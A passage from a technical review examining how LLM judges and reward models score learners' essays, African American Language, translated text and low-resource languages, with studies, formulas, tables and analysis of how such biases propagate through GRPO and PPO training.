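| Human rater | 45.3 | 60.1 | 50.4 |

When these judges' scores differed from the label, they were lower at least 96.9 percent of the time. Another judge, Jev Choice, scored cohesion 0.62 levels and grammar 1.77 levels below the label on average.

These judges are harshest where learners' errors are most visible, but this isn't necessarily a bias against learners. They might be just as harsh on essays by native speakers, which ELLIPSE doesn't include. Human raters who read only learners' essays may also rate the grammar highly when the writing is good for a learner, while an LLM judge may compare it with published prose.

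An earlier paper, *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024), found that ChatGPT and Llama also gave lower scores to essays with more language mistakes. A human rater's scores instead rose slightly with the number of mistakes (a correlation of 0.14 for misspellings), possibly because longer essays have room for more mistakes and often get better scores.

Fine-tuning on human ratings of learners' essays seems to remove the general harshness. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026) used a version of Gemma 3 27B fine-tuned on 480 such essays to score 12,100 other TOEFL essays, 1,100 from speakers of each of 11 languages. Human raters had sorted these essays into low, medium and high bands. The model placed 42 percent of the low-band essays and 27 percent of the high-band essays in the medium band, so it pulled scores towards the middle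 instead of marking everyone down.

But within the same band, the model scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish between 0.21 and 0.33 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 5, than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The table shows how far the scores for eight of the languages were above or below the average for their band, in standard deviations, and the share of each group's essays that human raters placed in the high band.

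| First language | Difference from band average | Essays in the high band (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German | +0.55 | 61.2 |
| French | +0.32 | 41.8 |
| Hindi | +0.29 | 58.4 |
| Spanish | +0.11 | 41.6 |
| Turkish | −0.01 | 35.8 |
| Chinese | −0.23 | 25.0 |
| Korean | −0.34 | 23.0 |
| Japanese | −0.34 | 17.1 |

Part of this pattern probably reflects real differences in writing quality. The medium band covers human ratings from 2.5 to 3.5, and a group with stronger writers will tend to have more of its medium essays near 3.5. Across all 11 languages, the ranking by score difference closely matches the ranking by share of high-band essays (rank correlation 0.96).

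A rough calculation suggests that this is not the whole explanation. If human ratings in each region follow a bell curve that reproduces the observed share of essays in each band, the European essays in the medium band should average about 0.1 points more than the East Asian ones, but the model's scores differ by 0.33. In the high band, the expected gap is about 0.15 and the actual gap is 0.30. Imprecise human ratings could explain some of the remainder, because a medium rating is more likely to be an underestimate when the writer comes from a stronger group. Gayed notes that the original, finer ratings or a second round of human rating would help settle the question.

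The amount of training data for each language does not explain the gap. The model's training data included 56 essays by Korean speakers and 52 by Spanish speakers, yet it scored Korean speakers below average and Spanish speakers above it. Gayed also describes an earlier study in which a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored Chinese, French, German and Spanish speakers more leniently than human raters did, and German speakers most leniently.

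Neither of these studies includes native writers. Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, compared native and non-native writers by using GPT-4o to score essays by American school students from 1 to 6. In a separate session, they asked GPT-4o to guess whether each writer was a native speaker. Among the writers it identified correctly, its scores for non-native students were further from the human scores than its scores for native students, by an average of 0.21 points. Among the others, the difference was 0.04 points in the opposite direction.

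Yang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's ability to recognise a writer's background contributes to scoring bias. But the essays it recognises as non-native are probably those with the most obvious signs of second-language writing, and these may be harder to score for other reasons. Average absolute error also doesn't show whether scores were too high or too low, so a larger error could mean that GPT-4o was too generous. Five of the six essay topics had between 26 and 60 non-native writers each, which makes the results for individual topics unreliable.

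GPT-4o was also poor at recognising native writers. It guessed correctly for about 82 percent of the students, but always answering "native" would have been right for 90 percent. It must have mistaken many native students for non-native ones, perhaps because native speakers' school essays also contain many errors.

### Reward models and African American Language

The direct evidence on reward models comes from a study of African American Language, a dialect with its own regular grammar. Mire and colleagues tested 17 models, 12 with a scalar output and five that use DPO's implicit reward. They removed programming questions from RewardBench, which left 1,843 pairs of answers. They then converted the text into the dialect with two sets of ten rules. One set changes the grammar, for example by dropping "is", and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

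All 17 models were less accurate when the prompts and both answers were in the converted dialect. Accuracy fell by 4 points on average and by 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 models. In one example, the user asks for help interpreting blood test results, and the prompt is identical in both versions. InternLM2 20B scored the answer that recommended a doctor higher when the answers were in mainstream English, but scored the one that offered to review the results higher when the answers were in the converted dialect.

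Mire and colleagues also compared each answer's score in mainstream English with its score after conversion into the dialect. All 17 models scored the mainstream English versions higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. The effect size is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences, and by convention 0.8 counts as large.

The preference remained when the prompt was in the converted dialect and only the answer varied, with effect sizes of 0.34 to 0.85, compared with 0.39 to 0.96 when the prompt was in mainstream English. A per-prompt offset cannot explain this, so the preference depends on the text of the answer. However, speakers of the dialect did not write the converted answers.

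### Artificial and natural dialect

The rules sometimes produce text that any speaker would be unlikely to write. In the printed examples, "upload" becomes "uploat", "make" becomes "mac", and "each other" becomes "eat otha". The results also combine formal vocabulary with phonetic spelling, as in "It go against ma values to promote harmful and discriminatory ideas." Such a sentence could score low because of the dialect's grammar, the spelling or the odd mixture.

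Speakers of the dialect had checked both sets of rules. They judged each grammar rule to be at least 91.4 percent accurate. For the pronunciation rules, linguistics students who speak the dialect gave 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The students rated social media posts, where spelling by sound is much more common than in a chatbot's refusal.

Mire and colleagues also compared reward model scores for 2,365 human-written texts in African American Language, mostly tweets, with scores for human-written mainstream English versions. The table shows effect sizes for eight of the models. Positive values mean that the model scored mainstream English higher.

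| | Rule-converted | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral 7B | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| Eurus RM 7B | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GRM Llama 3 8B | 0.87 | −0.26 |
| InternLM2 20B | 0.78 | −0.05 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B (implicit reward) | 0.48 | −0.49 |
| SOLAR 10.7B (implicit reward) | 0.47 | −0.65 |
| Qwen1.5 7B Chat (implicit reward) | 0.44 | 0.34 |

With human-written text, 11 of the 17 models score African American Language higher than mainstream English, nine of them significantly. The other six score mainstream English significantly higher. The three models that most strongly favour the dialect all use implicit rewards. For the 12 scalar reward models, effect sizes are between −0.26 and 0.33, much smaller than most of those for rule-converted text.

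This does not prove that reward models treat natural dialect fairly. The tweets had no prompts, so the models scored each one as an answer to an empty string, which is very different from the data they were trained on. A reward model might also accept dialect in a casual post but penalise it in an answer to a medical question. The human-written test changes the source of the dialect, the type of text and the prompt, and any of these could explain why the results differ.

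Bad spelling might account for much of the effect in the rule-converted text. In the experiments by Wu and colleagues, missing letters lowered InternLM2 20B's accuracy by 6 points and conversion to African American Language lowered it by 4, although the two tests used different selections of questions. A control with mainstream grammar and an equal number of misspellings would show how much of the penalty comes from spelling. Ideally, speakers of the dialect would also write their own answers to ordinary prompts.

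### Questions in dialect, answers unchanged

A reward model's score may also depend on the dialect of the question. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle Yang (2026) had ten reward models score correct answers to 1,200 reasoning problems. The models scored each answer twice, once after the problem in mainstream English and once after the same problem in African American Language.

Five of the models scored the answers significantly higher after the mainstream version, three scored them significantly higher after the dialect version, and the other two showed no clear difference. Averaged over the models, answers to algorithm problems scored 0.43 points higher after the mainstream version, but answers to planning problems scored 0.14 points higher after the dialect version. These effects are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

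Yang argues that the difference should be zero if reward models score only meaning, but a per-prompt offset could produce one without changing which answer a model prefers. Differences this small would usually have a limited effect even on a filter with a single cut-off. The differences also have no stable direction to correct. Two reward models from the same developer, built on different versions of Llama 3.1 8B, had average differences of +0.41 and −0.19.

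The same issue arises with questions written by English learners, but research on these questions mostly studies the models that answer them rather than the reward models that score the answers. *Native Design Bias* (2024), for example, compares how language models perform for native and non-native English speakers.

*The Dialect Tax* also examines isolated tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. The reward models scored each token as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than tokens found only in the mainstream texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, because the two groups also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer in any variety of English.

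The same test includes Indian and Singaporean English, which are especially relevant here because many of their speakers learned another language first, though both also have native speakers. The Singaporean tokens scored 0.40 standard deviations higher than the mainstream ones, while the Indian tokens averaged almost the same (0.03 higher). The models disagreed on Indian English, however, and one of the ten, Skywork-Reward Gemma 2 27B, strongly favoured the mainstream tokens.

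These figures are weak evidence of how a reward model would score a whole answer from someone in Mumbai or Singapore. The Indian and Singaporean texts were generated by rules, and Yang reports only single-token scores for them. Indian English is distinctive partly because of how its speakers combine ordinary words, which a test of isolated tokens cannot measure.

### From dialect to second-language writing

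Some of the results for dialect probably carry over to learners because the texts share features. The learner's "Oil give energy" and the dialect example "It go against ma values" both lack the verb ending "-s", and both learners and speakers of African American Language sometimes omit "is". A reward model receives only the text, so if it lowers an answer's score for a missing ending, it should usually do so whoever wrote the answer. But the published scores are for whole converted texts, not single features, so they don't show how much a missing ending lowers the score. They also provide no evidence about errors typical of learners, such as choosing the wrong preposition.

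The rule-converted texts may even be better evidence about learners than about the dialect, because they are full of spellings that a reader would take for mistakes. Together with the results for LLM judges, they make it likely that reward models give lower scores to learners' answers with many errors. They don't show how much lower, because learners rarely write "otha" for "other".

It would be a mistake to apply the same conclusion to fluent second-language writers, whose English has few errors and resembles translated text in some ways. The closest evidence for them is the experiment with conference papers, where LLM judges showed almost no preference. Annotators whose prejudice leads them to hear African American Language as offensive are also unlikely to react the same way to a learner's missing article.

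Testing reward models on learners' writing would not be difficult. *Beyond Agreement* (2024) uses error-corrected versions of TOEFL and ELLIPSE essays to test automated essay scorers, and a reward model could score the original and corrected essays given the same prompt. Researchers could get evidence closer to ordinary use by asking learners to answer typical chatbot questions, correcting only the language errors, and having readers confirm that the content has not changed. Comparing learners' error-free answers with native speakers' answers of equal quality would separate a penalty for mistakes from a penalty for sounding non-native.

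## Why would a text's origin change its score?

An evaluator receives no label marking a text as translated, so origin can affect a score only through the text's wording or how the evaluator processes it. Within a language, the best-supported reason an evaluator prefers one text to another is that the preferred text's wording is more predictable. Across languages, however, scores tend to rise with the evaluator's uncertainty about the text. Both findings are correlations, and other causes could explain much of them.

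### Predictable wording

A language model is trained to assign high probability to the text in its training data. An evaluator built from this model may therefore give familiar wording higher scores, which would favour smooth translations over idiomatic native writing.

The main evidence comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to favour their own answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) had eight models judge pairs of chatbot answers that people had already voted on. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5 percent of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5 percent of the time when they preferred the other model's.

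Wataoka and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own answers because those answers have low perplexity for them. They grouped pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared each judge's choices with people's. The comparison matters because a predictable answer may simply be a better one. Four of the six open models they tested favoured the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did, and later tests with Llama models gave the same result. For the four models, it made little difference whether the judge had written the answer itself, so the preference could extend to translations.

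Perplexity does not explain all of the results. One of the four models, from the OpenAssistant project, slightly undervalued its own answers even though they were also more predictable to it than other models' answers. The perplexity test excluded GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference, because OpenAI does not release the necessary probabilities. In one example, a user asks for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 first explains that it cannot see physical objects. People preferred an answer that went straight to the list, but GPT-4 chose its own. It may have learned that such disclaimers are good practice, regardless of how predictable they are.

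*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares how judges treat their own and other models' answers when the answers have similar perplexity. On its scale, 1 means no self-preference. Among the most predictable (lowest-perplexity) answers, self-preference was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for medical questions, so predictability explains at most part of the programming result.

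Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to human texts and their back-translations. For a text x with T tokens, they define

CSS(x) = −(1/T) Σ log P(x_t | x_en, x_<t).

This is the average surprisal of each token, given the tokens before it and an English translation of the text, x_en. They then compare the two versions:

SSR = CSS(machine version) / CSS(human version).

If the machine version averages 1.6 per token and the human version 2.0, the ratio of machine to human is 0.8. This ratio tended to be lower when the judge chose the machine version, so the judge seems to favour predictable text.

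However, the English translation in the formula makes literal wording easier to predict, and a judge grading a Zulu answer has no English version of it. The ratio may therefore measure literalness more than predictability. Quality could also explain the pattern, because an accurate, fluent back-translation is usually more predictable than a flawed one, so a judge that scored only quality could produce the same result. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) raises this problem for self-preference and subtracts an independent judgement of quality from the judge's score. The same correction would help here.

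A cleaner test would leave translation out. Native speakers could write two equally good versions of an answer, one with more predictable wording than the other. If judges preferred the predictable version, that would show they reward predictability itself.

### Closeness to English

Multilingual models learn mostly from English, so they may process other languages with internal patterns that formed on English text. Text that fits these patterns might get a better score. Zhang and colleagues measure the fit with an alignment score:

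LAS(x) = (1/L) Σ cos(h_l(x), c_l).

Here h_l(x) is the vector that represents the text at layer l of the model, c_l is the average vector for English text at that layer, and L is the number of layers. The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The difference between the two versions is

CAD = LAS(human version) − LAS(machine version).

If the human version scores 0.60 and the machine version 0.65, CAD is −0.05, which means the machine version is closer to English. In the main analysis, the judge chose the machine version less often as CAD rose, so it tended to choose the machine version when that version was closer to English than the human version was.

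The paper's appendix reports the reverse, that the machine version won more often as CAD rose, but still calls this a bias towards English. It also describes CAD as the structural difference between a translation and its source, which the formula doesn't measure. Under either description, a rising win rate would mean the judge preferred text less like English. Because of this contradiction, closeness to English has weaker support as an explanation than predictability does.

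There is some indirect evidence that a language's closeness to English affects how accurate judges are. When Zhou, Luo and colleagues had seven judges compare two answers in the same language, accuracy was higher in Italian than in Chinese or Japanese, even though Chinese and Japanese have more text on the web. But this higher accuracy does not mean that judges favour text that resembles English.

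A text can also appear close to English for trivial reasons, such as names and numbers in Latin script. To test directly whether closeness to English raises scores, researchers could shift a model's internal vectors towards the English average while leaving the text unchanged. If it does, the text's score should rise.

### Uncertainty about the language

Zhou and colleagues, who found that evaluators tend to give higher scores to languages with less text on the web, propose that uncertainty makes them lenient. An evaluator may have a weaker sense of what a good answer looks like in Hebrew than in English, and so hold Hebrew answers to a lower standard. They measure uncertainty as the total surprisal of an answer, given the prompt:

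NLL(x) = −Σ log P(t_j | t_<j, prompt).

They then describe the score of answer x in language ℓ as

score = f(x) + β · NLL(x) + b(ℓ) + ε.

The first term is the score the content deserves, β is the effect of surprisal, b(ℓ) is a fixed bonus or penalty for the language, and ε is noise.

Languages with higher total surprisal got higher rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.81 when results were averaged over four reward models and four kinds of task. The correlation was much less consistent across the 16 separate combinations of model and task, averaging 0.38 and ranging from −0.66 to 0.86.

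Surprisal also leaves much of the language effect unexplained. Adding the language to a regression that already included surprisal significantly improved the fit in 15 of the 16 combinations. For Skywork-Llama on the harder chat questions, surprisal alone explained 1.4 percent of the variance in scores, and adding the language raised this to 20.5 percent. For BTRM-Qwen on reasoning, the increase was smaller, from 21.9 to 24.6 percent.

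Uncertainty could raise these scores without any leniency. Suppose an evaluator mixes its estimate of an answer's quality, q, with a default score, m:

s = wq + (1 − w)m.

The weight w is lower when the evaluator understands the text less well. With a default of 3, lowering w from 0.9 to 0.6 raises the score of a bad answer worth 1 point from 1.2 to 1.8 and lowers the score of a good answer worth 5 points from 4.8 to 4.2. This would explain why Son and colleagues found scores closer together in low-resource languages, whereas leniency would raise the scores of good answers too.

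### Within one language and between languages

The judges in the back-translation experiment favoured text with low surprisal, but the reward models gave higher scores to languages with high surprisal. These results can both be true because the first compares two texts in one language and the second compares languages. The invented scores below show how.

| | Total surprisal | Score |
|---|---|---|
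| English, predictable wording | 100 | 1.0 |
| English, unusual wording | 140 | 0.6 |
| Hindi, predictable wording | 250 | 2.0 |
| Hindi, unusual wording | 290 | 1.6 |

In each language, the predictable version scores 0.4 points higher. But Hindi has more than twice the surprisal of English and scores one point higher on average. In the formula above, β is −0.01 and the fixed bonus for Hindi is 2.5 points larger than for English.

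Zhou and colleagues also fitted a separate regression within each of the 23 languages. The table gives the average slope for each reward model and task. The brackets show how many languages had a significantly positive slope, then how many had a significantly negative one.

| | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM-Qwen | +0.20 (3, 0) | +0.81 (23, 0) | +0.15 (2, 1) | +0.91 (23, 0) |
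| Skywork-Gemma | −0.09 (1, 0) | −0.88 (0, 3) | +0.72 (2, 0) | +1.97 (23, 0) |
| Skywork-Llama | −0.92 (0, 7) | −1.73 (0, 16) | +1.62 (16, 0) | +1.62 (19, 0) |
| URM-Llama | −1.38 (0, 16) | −1.33 (0, 23) | +1.12 (23, 0) | +0.37 (8, 0) |

On chat questions, three of the four models gave lower scores to answers with higher surprisal, as we would expect if reward models favored predictable text. On safety and reasoning questions, all four gave higher scores to answers with higher surprisal. Total surprisal grows with length, so the reasoning result may partly reflect higher scores for longer solutions. Even so, reward models do not always favor predictable wording.

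Skywork-Gemma's reasoning scores show the reverse of the invented example. Within every language, answers with higher surprisal scored higher, but across languages, higher surprisal went with lower scores (a correlation of −0.66).

Mixing the two levels could also distort the back-translation results. Judges seem to guess more in low-resource languages, so they pick the machine version closer to half the time. If back-translations in those languages are also more predictable than the human texts, pooling the languages would link predictability to machine wins even if no judge preferred predictable text. Zhang and colleagues do not report this relationship for each language separately.

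When a judge compares answers in two languages, both the languages and the perplexity of the individual answers matter. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference for an answer and that answer's relative perplexity, which would account for 9 to 16 percent of the variation. For the judge M-Prometheus, adding the languages improved the regression most for Yoruba and much less for Chinese. The researchers caution that their perplexity figures are noisy, partly because GPT-4.1 had rewritten the answers to fit each judge's style. This noise would make perplexity look less important than it is, and language more important.

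### Length

A tokenizer splits text into the pieces, called tokens, that a model processes, and it usually splits unfamiliar languages into more of them. Total surprisal therefore rises even if each token is no more surprising. Zhou and colleagues deliberately use the total, because dividing by the number of tokens would hide the difficulty of a language that has both more surprisal and more tokens. The total measures how improbable the whole text is, but it is hard to separate from length, as their figures for URM-Llama show. In the table, the token count is the total surprisal divided by the surprisal per token, and the score is the model's average over the four tasks.

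| | Total surprisal | Per token | Tokens (approximate) | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 9,441 | 33.97 | 278 | 0.93 |
| Hindi | 7,018 | 33.45 | 210 | 0.25 |
| Italian | 4,873 | 32.45 | 150 | −0.32 |
| Arabic | 4,853 | 31.55 | 154 | 0.26 |
| English | 3,603 | 33.52 | 107 | −0.30 |

Hebrew has 2.6 times the total surprisal of English and 2.6 times as many tokens, so total surprisal here is little more than a token count. A reward model that gave longer inputs higher scores would produce the same correlation between total surprisal and score, and Zhou and colleagues don't report a regression that controls for the number of tokens.

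The surprisal figures per token are also implausibly high. A model that guessed at random among the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama's vocabulary would average about 12 in natural logarithms, or 17 bits, and a trained model should average far less. Skywork-Gemma's total for the same English answers is 559, less than a sixth of the Llama figure. A calculation error seems likely, and if there is one, the correlation between surprisal and score may reflect length rather than uncertainty.

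Length cannot be the whole explanation either. Italian and Arabic text have nearly the same number of tokens, but their scores differ by 0.58. Italian text has 40 percent more tokens than English text but scores about the same. If URM-Llama simply rewarded extra tokens, its scores for chat answers within a language should rise with total surprisal, but they fall.

The best support for the uncertainty explanation comes from measures that do not use token probabilities. URM-Llama predicts five qualities of an answer, and answers scored higher in languages where these predictions disagreed more (a correlation of 0.73). For two LLM judges, Zhou and colleagues sampled five written judgements of each answer and measured how much their meaning varied. Answers also scored higher in languages with more varied judgements (correlations of 0.68 and 0.65). For individual answers, the judges' correlations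 were only 0.19 and 0.24. These measures don't count tokens, but the results would also fit a judge that misses faults in bad answers.

Within a language, a preference for longer text could raise the scores of translations that spell out what a native writer would leave implicit. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between an answer's length and its rating by a judge fine-tuned in the ordinary way, although longer answers may partly deserve their higher ratings. The texts in their back-translation pairs differ too little in length for a preference for length to explain the results.

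### Translated training data and human annotators

When one system translates both answers in a preference pair, any bonus the reward model gives translated text cancels out of the Bradley–Terry loss. Training on such pairs therefore does not directly teach the model to favor translations or remove a bonus it already has.

Training can teach a reward model to score translated text higher if the better answers in its training data are more often translations. Suppose a developer translates strong English answers into Hindi and pairs them with weaker answers that a small model wrote directly in Hindi. The reward model could then reduce its loss by rewarding features typical of translated text. Translated text in the language model's earlier, general training could have a more indirect effect by making translated wording more predictable.

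Zhang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on translated or synthetic data may amplify the bias, but their own results do not show a consistent effect. Across three datasets at three resource levels, an ordinarily fine-tuned judge chose the machine version more often than the original model did in four of the nine cases and less often in five. No average changed by more than 0.03. A better test would be to train several reward models on the same native preference pairs, back-translating the chosen answers for one model, the rejected answers for another, and both for a third.

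Reward models could also learn a preference from human annotators. If annotators like formal phrasing, for example, a reward model will learn to score formal text higher, including formal translations. Annotators are less likely to teach a direct preference for the subtle traces of translation, because people rarely notice them in a single text. They more plausibly teach the model to penalize learners' errors and dialect, which readers do notice.

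Wataoka and colleagues used human votes to separate people's preference for predictable answers from the bias the judges added. Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for native and translated answers.

### A judge trained to ignore the proposed causes

If predictability and closeness to English cause the bias, hiding them from a judge should reduce it. Zhang and colleagues designed DIBJudge to do this. A small model first converts the text into two sets of vectors, a "robust" representation Z_r and a "bias" representation Z_b. The judge receives only Z_r. Z_b exists to absorb the unwanted information during training, and the finished judge does not use it. Training minimises

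L = L_task + β L_compress + γ L_bias + λ L_cov,

where β, γ and λ set the importance of the last three terms.

The task loss is the usual one, which trains the judge to produce the right verdict.

The compression loss makes information expensive. Each number in Z_r is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and it costs

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²).

The number is pure noise and adds no penalty when its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. A mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 give a clear signal but add a penalty of about 3.8. Training therefore favours keeping only the details that improve the verdicts enough to outweigh their penalty.

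The bias loss trains Z_b on two tasks, one for each proposed cause. The first aligns Z_b with the representations of back-translated text. In the second, a small classifier uses Z_b to predict which of several probability bands the text falls into.

The covariance penalty discourages Z_r from carrying the same information as Z_b. It sums the squared covariances between the numbers in the two representations, so it grows when they vary together. Zero covariance guarantees independence only in special cases, such as when the variables are jointly Gaussian, so nonlinear relationships can survive. A stricter measure of dependence gave a slightly lower bias score in one test (0.138 against 0.142), but training took 2.78 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.18 times for the covariance penalty.

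DIBJudge did better than ordinary fine-tuning on all three biases that the researchers measured.

| | Ordinary fine-tuning | Compression only | DIBJudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of consistent verdicts for the machine version | 0.247 | 0.168 | 0.083 |
| Correlation between length and rating | 0.553 | 0.482 | 0.314 |
| Share of consistent verdicts for the judge's own answers | 0.314 | 0.276 | 0.219 |

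It reached 91.37 percent accuracy on M-RewardBench, 5.3 points above the Qwen3 8B model it started from and 2.8 points above mR3, which was trained on the same data.

The two representations separated much as intended. A linear classifier could tell human from machine text with 96.1 percent accuracy from Z_b, but only 50.3 percent from Z_r, where guessing would score 50. It scored 82.4 percent from an ordinary judge's representation. If Z_r contains no information about origin, DIBJudge should choose the machine version about half the time when both versions are equally good. If it almost never chose the machine version in such pairs, that would mean it can still detect origin or something correlated with it.

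The method helped least, in relative terms, in low-resource languages, where judges most often chose the machine version. On Belebele, it reduced how often they did so by about 85 percent in high- and medium-resource languages but only 17 percent in low-resource ones. The reduction was also smallest for low-resource languages on the other two datasets. We would expect this if judges in those languages often choose the machine version because they cannot read the text well, since hiding its origin would not fix that.

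### What DIBJudge's success proves about the cause

The full method's bias score varies widely within the paper. It is 0.083 in the comparison above, 0.031 in a test of the loss terms, 0.147 in a test of the two bias tasks, and 0.091 in a comparison of compression methods. Different models or test sets could account for the variation, but Zhang and colleagues do not explain it.

The disagreement affects the conclusion about causes. In the test of the loss terms, removing the bias loss raised the score only from 0.031 to 0.039, so training Z_b on the two proposed causes made almost no difference. In the test of the bias tasks, removing both tasks raised the score from 0.147 to 0.421. The two increases should be nearly the same, because the bias loss consists of those two tasks.

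Even the larger effect would not show that predictability is the cause. When the researchers replaced log-probability in the second task with the type-token ratio, which measures only the variety of a text's vocabulary, the bias score was 0.17 instead of 0.15. Many features of translated text occur together, so a branch that learns to detect one will also learn some of the others. The covariance penalty then removes all the features it has learned from Z_r.

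DIBJudge also reduced the effect of length and the preference for the judge's own answers, although the bias tasks targeted neither. It may be a better judge in general, one that relies less on surface features of any kind. A placebo would help test this. If training Z_b to predict something irrelevant, such as whether the word count is odd or even, reduced the bias just as much, the improvement could not come from hiding predictability or closeness to English.

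The results support a weaker causal claim. If the improvement is real, something in the original representation led the judge to make mistakes, and training either removed it or made the judge rely on it less. To identify it, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time in the texts themselves. For example, they could compare paraphrases that differ in surprisal but are equally close to English and rated equally by native readers.

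## What does this do to trained models and their users?

A biased score affects a trained model only if training compares answers that differ in the feature the evaluator rewards. A bonus for every Hindi answer usually cancels out, because training compares Hindi answers with other Hindi answers. A bonus for translated style still affects training whenever some of those answers sound translated and others don't.

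### Which score differences reach the policy model?

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common training method, makes this comparison explicit. The policy model writes several answers to a prompt, an evaluator scores them, and each score r_i becomes an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. The table shows the advantages of four invented answers to one Hindi question.

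| | Unbiased score | Advantage | With 2 points added for Hindi | With 0.5 points added for translated style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, idiomatic | 1.2 | +1.10 | +1.10 | +0.39 |
| Good, sounds translated | 1.0 | +0.55 | +0.55 | +1.16 |
| Weak, idiomatic | 0.6 | −0.55 | −0.55 | −1.16 |
| Weak, sounds translated | 0.4 | −1.10 | −1.10 | −0.39 |

The Hindi bonus raises each answer's score and the mean by the same 2 points, so it cancels. The style bonus goes to only two of the answers, so training now favours the good but translated-sounding answer three times as strongly as the better, idiomatic one.

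Dividing by the standard deviation can also turn a tiny bias into a large one. Suppose the four answers are equally good and the style bonus is only 0.02. The advantages are then +0.87 and −0.87, the same as with a bonus of 2. Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) limit this effect in *Outside the Purview of the Reward* by never dividing by less than 0.05, which would shrink these advantages to +0.2 and −0.2. Near-ties are common. In their Indian-language instruction task, the limit applied to 39 percent of the groups whose scores differed at all.

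Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older method used for InstructGPT, subtracts a reward predicted by a second model, the value model, instead of a group average. Once the value model has learned that Hindi prompts earn 2 extra points, the subtraction cancels the bonus. Until then, the bonus adds noise but no consistent direction, since training cannot make every answer more likely at once. But PPO does not necessarily rescale the scores for each prompt. If an evaluator scores good and bad Hindi answers closer together than English ones, the model may learn less from Hindi prompts. GRPO's division would correct this if the gaps between scores all shrank by the same proportion.

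The next table compares the main uses of scores, assuming that all the answers to a prompt are in the same language.

| Use of the scores | Equal bonus for every answer in a language | Bonus for translated style |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of several answers | No effect | Can change which answer wins |
| Labelling preference pairs for DPO | No effect | Can swap the labels |
| PPO | Noise until the value model learns it | Changes what the model learns |
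| GRPO | No effect | Changes what the model learns, even if tiny |
| One cut-off for all prompts | Changes which answers pass | Changes which answers pass |

A reward model's bias also has to come up during training to affect the trained model. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) used the Starling reward model to score each of 181 countries as the answer to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The resulting ranking closely matched American opinion polls from 2017 and 2023, with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.85. But the chat model trained with this reward model did not adopt the ranking, and its preferences stayed close to those of the model it started from. Ryan and colleagues suggest this is because the training prompts rarely raised such questions. A bias about translated style is likely to come up during training,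 because that style can appear in an answer to any question.

### When answers to one prompt are in different languages

A language bonus no longer cancels out if a model answers the same Hindi question sometimes in Hindi and sometimes in English. Raj and colleagues may have seen the consequences in a model for English and eight Indian languages. They trained it with GRPO on mathematics, structured data, office tasks and multiple-choice questions, using rewards that ignored the language of the answer. In groups of answers that contained both scripts, those in Latin script earned 0.168 points more on average.

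On a test with questions about passages in Indian languages, the trained model gave 91.7 percent of its answers in English, up from 8.7 percent. Its F1 score, which measures how closely answers match the correct ones on a scale of 0 to 100, fell from 36.5 to 17.2 on this test but rose from 67.2 to 78.9 on the English version.

The reward gap probably contributed to the switch, but the experiment does not prove it. The Latin-script answers may have earned higher rewards because they were more often correct. The gap was also only 0.066 when the researchers included very short answers. The scores came from task-specific graders, not from a reward model trained on human preferences. Nearly all of the gap came from structured data and office tasks, which can require English field names and commands.

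Guo, Wakaki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Route Languages for Multilingual Policy Optimization*, deliberately mix languages within a group, because a model sometimes knows a fact in one language but not in another. In one example, their model wrongly placed Ferragamo's flagship store in Rome when it answered in Japanese or English, but correctly named Florence in French. They score each answer by its similarity to a reference answer, and found that equally good translations get different scores depending on the pair of languages. One of their corrections is

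r = s − λ(μ_pair − μ_all),

where s is the raw similarity, μ_pair is the average similarity of correct translations for that pair of languages, μ_all is the average over all pairs, and λ sets the strength of the correction. If correct translations average 0.80 for one pair and 0.90 overall, a λ of 1 adds 0.10 to each score for that pair.

The full method raised the accuracy of a small Qwen model on school mathematics from 24.9 to 38.3 percent, compared with 32.3 percent for GRPO in a single language. For a larger Gemma model, the average over all benchmarks was only 0.2 points higher than with ordinary GRPO. The similarity score is not a reward model either, but a developer could use parallel texts to estimate the same kind of correction for a reward model.

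### A fluent model trained by clumsy judges

A style bonus can do harm only if the policy model produces that style. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that already writes fluent Norwegian stays fluent when the judge rewarding it is not fluent. They compared three chat models descended from Mistral Nemo 12B.

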